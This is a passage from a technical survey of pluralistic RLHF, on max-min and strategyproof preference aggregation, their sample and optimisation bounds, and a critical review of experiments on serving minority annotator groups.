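where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions in the class and $D$ measures how hard it is to explore. Averaged over rounds, the first term fades and $\zeta^2/\beta$ remains. With $\zeta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is 0.025 per round, up to a constant. Their algorithm needs to know $\zeta$ in advance, although they describe a way to search over possible values.

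This bound depends on the square of the misfit, which is much better than the linear term derived above. Under max-min, the bound would probably lose this square when groups want opposite things. All four papers treat a single reward. A developer could fit such a class separately for each group, but would then need enough comparisons from each one.

### Annotators who answer strategically

Every sample count so far assumes that labellers report their preferences honestly, though with some noise. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who try to steer the policy. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can get a better policy for themselves by misreporting, and they prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

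An example showing that labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences to a method that maximises average welfare also applies to max-min. Suppose two responses have features $a=(½, ½)$ and $b=(¾, 0)$. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. If both are honest, the max-min policy always gives $a$, which is worth ½ to each. Now suppose labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with weights $(1,-1)$. Response $a$ then appears to be worth 0 to labeller 1, so the policy gives $b$ 40% of the time. Labeller 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

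Lying about the pair $a$ and $b$ means choosing $b$ 68% of the time instead of 56%, which would be hard to detect from a few labels. A small minority is especially vulnerable to this. If it has ten annotators, each supplies a tenth of the data on a group whose preferences may determine the whole policy.

For the average-welfare method, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest labeller can reduce welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about. A strategyproof method, in which no labeller can gain by lying, also has a large worst-case loss. With $k$ labellers and rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, every such method loses at least $(k-1)/k$ in welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule and applies a classical theorem that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed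 voter or choose between two fixed options, either of which can result in very low welfare.

Their compromise, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, limits the gain from lying instead of removing it:

1. Fit a reward parameter to each labeller's comparisons and put a confidence set around it.
2. Take the median of the labellers' parameters, one coordinate at a time, for every combination of values in the confidence sets.
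3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case value over these medians.

A median resists exaggeration because moving a value further out on the same side doesn't change it. If each labeller makes $n$ comparisons, lying gains labeller $i$ at most about $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$. The coverage norm $\kappa_i$ here has to hold for every policy, since a lie could lead to any of them. The loss in average welfare is, up to logarithms, at most of order

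$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Extra labellers shrink the term $\sqrt{d/k}$, which comes from using a median instead of an average, but they increase the other term. For a fixed total of $T$ comparisons, the best number of labellers is about $T^{1/4}$, and the loss then falls only as $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the loss takes 256 times as much data. In the running example, with all constants and $\kappa$ set to 1 and the logarithms included, reducing each term to 0.1 takes about 150,000 labellers who make 250 trillion comparisons each.

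The theorem also assumes that the average features of the available policies fill a box, so that a policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That is implausible for text, where longer answers tend to be more detailed.

The median is a poor fit for group fairness. If 10% of labellers care strongly about a feature and 90% don't care at all, the median weight on that feature is zero. Such a split also breaks the approximation behind the $\sqrt{d/k}$ term, which holds only when the median is close to the average. The median protects against liars by limiting the effect of a small number of extreme reports, but it also limits the effect of a sincere minority, whose reports look the same in the data.

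### Exact optimisation

The theorems about policies assume that the learner finds the exact maximiser of its objective. It can do this for a short list of candidate responses by scoring each one and reweighting the reference policy. Latham and Moharrami use two candidates per prompt in their experiment. But GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and the normalising constant of the Gibbs policy sums over all of them, which is too many to enumerate.

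Mukherjee and colleagues state their theorem for the exact maximiser, then train with PPO or with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch average. Both algorithms update a network's weights from sampled responses for a limited number of steps. The minimax argument that turned max-min into a search over group weights relies on mixtures of policies, but the network can't represent every policy, and it may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies even if it can represent each one.

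Suppose training stops at a policy whose pessimistic objective is $\omega$ below the maximum. The middle bracket in the proof of the $1/N_u$ bound is then at most $\omega$ instead of zero, so the bound on the loss grows by $\omega$. More comparisons don't reduce $\omega$, and measuring it for a language model requires knowing the maximum. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates the errors of policy training in a similar way, and points out that accurate optimisation can't make up for a policy class that contains no good policy. A better reward model doesn't close the gap either, a limitation that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) acknowledges in its own correction.

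Latham and Moharrami bound the optimisation error explicitly for the protected minimum. Their algorithm trains on $r_1+\lambda r_2$, the target population's reward plus $\lambda$ times the protected group's, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the policy meets the floor. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the largest errors in the two estimated rewards, and $R$ an upper limit on $\lambda$. After $T$ steps,

$$\text{shortfall from the floor} \le e_2 + \frac{\hat L R}{T+1}, \qquad \text{loss} \le \min\Big\{2e_1,\frac{e_1^2}{2\beta}\Big\} + R\,e_2,$$

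where $\hat L$ measures how quickly the protected group's reward responds to $\lambda$. The target population's error enters as a square when it is small, while the protected group's error enters linearly and $R$ multiplies it.

$R$ can be large when the floor is hard to meet. The theorem assumes that some policy exceeds the floor. If that policy exceeds it by only 0.1, and gives the target population 1 less reward than ignoring the floor would, then $R$ is about 10. Keeping $R\,e_2$ below 0.1 then requires an $e_2$ below 0.01, which takes 100 times as many protected-group comparisons as an $e_2$ of 0.1.

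A second algorithm guarantees with high probability that the policy meets the floor. It raises the floor by $e_2$ and searches for $\lambda$ by bisection. Each step compares the policy's exact expected reward with the raised floor, and when the two are close, an average over sampled responses can fall on the wrong side. Latham and Moharrami describe exact evaluation as a substantial assumption for open-ended text, and say that sampled gradients need a separate analysis.

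### Which theorem needs which assumption

All the theorems in the table also need good coverage for their bounds to be small.

| Theorem | Whose label it is | Bradley-Terry | Linear reward on fixed features | Honest annotators | Exact optimisation | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform RLHF (Zhu and colleagues) | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One true reward for everybody |
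| Max-min with shared traits (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Known group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, finite response set | $K$ shared traits, one worst-off group |
| Max-min with separate models (the $1/N_u$ bound) | Known group | Yes | Yes, or a general class that contains the true reward | Yes | Yes, or add $\omega$ | Fixed zero point |
| Max-min with common directions (Zhong and colleagues) | Known party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, deterministic policies only | Parties use all $K$ directions to a similar degree, fixed zero point |
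| Von Neumann winner (Zhong and colleagues) | Known party | No | No | Yes | Yes, finite prompts and responses | Equal weight for each party |
| Protected minimum (Latham and Moharrami) | Both groups label every pair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exact Gibbs policies, finite prompts and responses | Calibrated floor that some policy exceeds |
| Median of labellers (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Known labeller | Yes | Yes | No, but bounds the gain from lying | Yes | Average features fill a box, median close to the average |

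## What experiments with small minorities show

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so it should do badly when one group supplies few comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by repeating a small experiment from the original MaxMin-RLHF work, in which a language model continues IMDb film reviews. The majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants short ones. As the minority's share of the comparisons fell from 20% to 1%, the minority's average score dropped well below what a policy trained on the true rewards achieves. MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to come close to parity between the groups.

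Chakraborty and colleagues also used a 20% minority in the original experiment and found that the policy served both groups. In a larger test with the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, they trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal numbers of users from two groups. For one pair of groups, the resulting policy beat the base model 60% of the time by the second group's standards, compared with 45% for a single-reward policy trained on a ten-to-one mixture. A single-reward policy trained on a balanced mixture reached 52%, so the method accounts for about 8 of the 15 points and the balanced data for the rest. In the two other pairs, the method's gains over the balanced single-reward policy were 2 and 3 points. GPT-4 judged each policy on 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Neither experiment tests MaxMin-RLHF on a minority smaller than 20%.

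### Groups made from scoring rules

To compare SharedRep-RLHF with MaxMin-RLHF, Mukherjee and colleagues used three tasks, each with two artificial groups:

| Task | Policy model | Reward model | Majority wants | Minority wants | Traits $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Brevity | 70% positive sentiment, 30% brevity | 2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | GPT-2 large | 80% brevity, 20% correctness | 80% Socratic style, 20% correctness | 16 |
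| Dialogue (Anthropic-HH) | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | GPT-2 large | 70% harmlessness, 30% helpfulness | Helpfulness | 2 |

Software generates all the preferences by scoring both responses with the group's rule and marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The scores for sentiment, Socratic style, helpfulness and harmlessness come from other trained models. In the film-review task, the majority wants brevity and the minority mostly wants positive reviews, so these groups differ from those in the replication.

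These labels contain no noise. A response that scores 0.51 always beats one that scores 0.50, whereas Bradley-Terry annotators would choose it barely more than half the time. Doubling all of one group's scores would leave every label the same, so the labels determine neither the scale nor the zero point of the group's rewards. If a reward model can rank every pair correctly, logistic fitting keeps pushing its scores further apart for as long as training continues. Policy training compares the two groups' learned rewards to decide which group is worst-off, so the result can depend on how long each reward model trained.

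The comparison uses two measures, a group's mean score and its win rate. The win rate is the proportion of prompts on which a policy scores higher than the gold policy. The gold policy is a max-min policy trained on the true scores.

### Film reviews

With a minority share of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raises the minority's mean score from 0.590 to 0.687, closing about 44% of the gap to the gold policy's score of 0.808.

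| Minority share | Minority score, MaxMin | Minority score, SharedRep | Majority score, MaxMin | Majority score, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Gold policy | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.848 |

At every share, SharedRep-RLHF also raises the lower of the two groups' scores, which max-min is supposed to maximise. At a 1% share, that score rises from 0.445 to 0.687, the best result for SharedRep-RLHF in any of the three tasks.

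MaxMin-RLHF's very poor results are harder to explain. Under this method, the majority scores lower than the minority at every share. When the majority supplies 99% of the comparisons, it scores 0.445, about half its score under the gold policy. A shortage of minority labels can't make the majority's reward model inaccurate. It could still hurt both groups indirectly, if the learned rewards made the minority look worst-off and policy training then optimized for a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

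SharedRep-RLHF has higher minority win rates than MaxMin-RLHF, by 0.8 to 7.5 percentage points, but mostly lower majority win rates. At a 5% minority share, its majority score is higher (0.670 against 0.567), yet its majority win rate is only 15%, compared with 34% for MaxMin-RLHF. A mixture of very short and very long reviews from MaxMin-RLHF could explain this difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that MaxMin-RLHF's higher majority win rates may reflect a bias towards the majority, but this is hard to reconcile with its lower majority scores.

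### School mathematics

The methods differ most on the mathematics task. At a 5% minority share, the minority win rate is 25.3% for SharedRep-RLHF and 4.9% for MaxMin-RLHF. At 15% and 20%, however, MaxMin-RLHF has the higher minority score and win rate.

| Minority share | Minority score, MaxMin | Minority score, SharedRep | Minority win rate, MaxMin | Minority win rate, SharedRep | Majority score, MaxMin | Majority score, SharedRep |
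|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% | 0.687 | 0.609 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% | 0.522 | 0.599 |
| Gold policy | 0.415 | 0.415 | – | – | 0.784 | 0.784 |

In the AAAI version, Mukherjee and colleagues write that SharedRep-RLHF "again dominates" on minority win rate, with gains of 9.8 to 20.4 points. That range covers only the three smallest minority shares. At 15% and 20%, SharedRep-RLHF is behind by 5.6 and 8.9 points. In the appendix of the September 2025 version, they acknowledge that MaxMin-RLHF has higher minority scores at these shares, but say that the majority does worse as a result. At 15%, however, the majority also scores slightly higher under MaxMin-RLHF.

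The 20-point gain highlighted in the abstract depends on an odd result for MaxMin-RLHF. Its minority score falls from 0.239 at a 1% minority share to 0.137 at a 5% share, even though it has five times as many minority comparisons. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, but extra data shouldn't cause a drop of 0.1, so repeated training runs would probably differ by much more than these margins suggest. If MaxMin-RLHF's win rate had been the same at the 5% share as at the 1% share, the gain would have been about 5 points.

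A data shortage doesn't seem to explain the scores for SharedRep-RLHF either. Its minority score falls from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share rises from 1% to 20%. If too few minority comparisons were limiting the score, it should rise.

### Dialogue

In the dialogue task, the majority is the worse-off group under both MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF, and it scores lower under SharedRep-RLHF. With a 1% minority, switching from MaxMin-RLHF to SharedRep-RLHF lowers the majority's mean score from −0.119 to −0.329 and raises the minority's from −0.038 to 0.017. The max-min outcome, which is the lower of the two scores, is therefore worse by 0.21. With a 10% minority, the majority's score falls only slightly, from −0.221 to −0.244.

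Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from this task that SharedRep-RLHF can serve the minority better without compromising the majority. They cite the majority's win rate, which rises from 41% to 43% at the 1% share. But the majority's mean score falls by more than ten times its margins of about ±0.015. For the mean to fall while the win rate rises, the responses that lose must lose by more than before. The minority's gain of 0.055 is uncertain, because each of the two scores being compared has a margin of ±0.024.

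The paper presents this as a task in which the minority isn't the worst-off group. Under the gold policy, however, the minority is worst-off, with a score of 0.032 against 0.442 for the majority. As in the earlier theoretical examples, which group is worst-off depends on the policy. It also depends on the zero point of each group's scores, and here the scores come from two publicly available reward models that nobody calibrated against each other. Subtracting 0.4 from all of the minority's scores would make the minority worst-off under both methods, and SharedRep-RLHF would then have the better max-min outcome.

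### Changing the share does not measure the rates

Mukherjee and colleagues vary the minority's share but keep the total number of comparisons fixed, and they neither vary nor report the entropy gap. Their experiments therefore can't confirm the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate or the theorem's result that a smaller entropy gap requires more samples.

The experiments allow a rough check on how much the minority's own comparisons matter. If sampling error in the minority's reward caused the entire shortfall from the gold policy, and this error fell as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, reducing the minority's share from 20% to 1% would multiply the shortfall by about 4.5. In the film-review task, the minority's shortfall under MaxMin-RLHF grows from 0.135 to 0.218, a factor of 1.6. Under SharedRep-RLHF it grows from 0.083 to 0.121, a factor of 1.5, although the error bound in the SharedRep lemma doesn't depend on the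 share.

Neither result refutes a bound, because the bounds are upper limits and concern the max-min objective rather than the minority's score. But the slow growth suggests that most of the shortfall at a 20% share has causes that more minority labels wouldn't remove, such as the frozen features or the policy training.

A more informative experiment would fix the minority's comparisons at, say, 1,000 and raise the majority's from 1,000 to 99,000. If SharedRep-RLHF transfers what it learns from the majority, the minority's score should improve. Fixing the majority's comparisons and varying the minority's would show how much the minority's own comparisons improve that score.

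### What could explain the gains with two groups

All three tasks have at least as many traits as groups, so exact maximum likelihood would give both methods the same reward estimates. Any real gain must therefore come from the way the models train. The explanations below are conjecture.

The separate minority model may not have finished training. The dialogue task uses 10,000 rows, so if each row yields one comparison, a 1% minority has 100 comparisons. With batches of 64 and three passes over the data, its separate reward model gets six updates. SharedRep-RLHF trains both groups together, so the shared layer gets about 470 updates. If the batches mix the groups at random, about 220 of those include at least one minority comparison. The film-review task uses batches of 512 and five passes, so a separate model for a minority with 512 or fewer comparisons would get only five updates.

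The shared layer could also constrain the minority's reward. With $K=2$, each group's output unit can only combine two directions, which the majority's comparisons mostly determine. In a short training run, the minority's reward might stay close to those two directions. This would resemble the recipe of freezing the large groups' reward models and fitting only a few coefficients to the minority's data. It would help most where the two groups' tastes overlap or are roughly opposite, as with brevity and Socratic elaboration.

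A third possibility is that joint training brings the learned rewards closer together in scale, so that the policy stage more often selects the right group as worst-off. With noise-free labels, the size of the learned rewards depends on the training procedure, so two separate models trained with very different numbers of updates could end up on very different scales.

The results for different values of $K$ fit an explanation based on training. In the film-review task, Mukherjee and colleagues tried $K$ = 2, 4, 16 and 32 traits. The minority score rose most with 32, but they chose 2 for its balance between the groups and its win rates. Any difference between these settings must again come from training or chance. Choosing $K$ after seeing the scores also gave SharedRep-RLHF a small advantage over MaxMin-RLHF, which has no such setting.

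The experiments don't include $K=1$, which is uniform RLHF, or any other uniform baseline. They therefore can't show how much either method gains over uniform RLHF, or how many more comparisons it needs.

Two easy controls would test these conjectures: giving the separate minority model as many updates as the shared one, and randomising the majority's labels before joint training. If the minority gains just as much when the majority's labels are random, the gain doesn't come from shared tastes.

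### Separating the groups without policy training

A pooled reward model can fail even when no group is small. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups. One group wanted concise answers, another wanted detailed answers, and the third wanted technical, formal answers. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts and followed their group's taste 80% to 85% of the time. The paper's method sorts the comparisons into three clusters without using the group labels and fits a separate logistic regression to each.

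| Group | One pooled reward model | A separate model for each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All comparisons | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The 21-point gain in overall accuracy is large. The study's other main result, that the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrinks from 15.9 to 9.6 points, is much less certain. The test set consisted of a quarter of the raters, with about 80 comparisons per group. On samples of that size, three equally accurate models would typically show a gap of about 9 points by chance.

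Gopinadh and colleagues call group 1 the majority and the others minorities, although each group has 20 raters. Their results are therefore evidence about conflicting tastes, but not about groups with a small share of the raters. They also stop at the reward models and don't train one policy to serve all three groups.

The study shows how pessimistic the worst-case bounds can be. Each separate model had 768 features and only about 240 training comparisons. At that ratio, the error bound for a single group guarantees almost nothing. The models still predicted about two-thirds of the choices correctly, because tastes that depend mostly on length are easy to learn.

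In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared a pooled reward model with personalised alternatives on DSP, a benchmark with common and rare preference styles. The pooled model predicted 78.8% of the majority's preferences and 31.5% of the minority's. P-RLHF, an existing method for personalising a reward model, raised the minority's accuracy to 69.7%, and giving the minority more weight in the loss brought it to 72.7%. PAFO starts from the pooled model, fine-tunes a copy on each minority group's data, and trains one model to reproduce the predictions of all the specialised ones. It reached 74.5% for the minority and 78.7% for the majority. The minority's comparisons evidently contained enough information to learn its preferences, but pooling them with the majority's kept the model from learning those preferences.

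### Real annotators

Studies of real groups are rare partly because, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) points out, public preference datasets seldom include detailed demographics. One exception is PRISM, which records conversations with language models, people's ratings of the responses, and information about each rater.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Deepak et al., 2026) used PRISM raters from seven countries. A global reward model predicted 58.6% of their preferences on average. Fine-tuning it separately on each country's comparisons is another way for a small group to build on what a model has learned from everyone else, and it raised the average to 62.1%. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points for Mexico but fell by 2.3 for South Africa.

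Their own method keeps only the pairs on which a country's raters disagree with the global model, about a third to a half of the data, and gives strong disagreements less weight. It reached 63.4% accuracy. Without the weighting, accuracy fell to 46.9%, probably because a model trained only on disagreements learns to reverse the global model even where the country's raters agree with it.

*MixDPO* (2026) compares education groups in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Groups with fewer comparisons tend to have lower preference margins, meaning that the trained model favours their chosen responses less strongly. Small samples could explain this pattern, but the groups may also differ in what they want and how consistently they choose. Separating these causes requires training on progressively smaller samples from the same group, and none of these results comes from such an experiment.

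Factors other than the number of comparisons also matter. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset for aligning models with values in different countries, describes PRISM as too small to train country-specific models. But PLURAL's own data, with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil, gave better results than Community Alignment's 53,988 and 32,648 rows.
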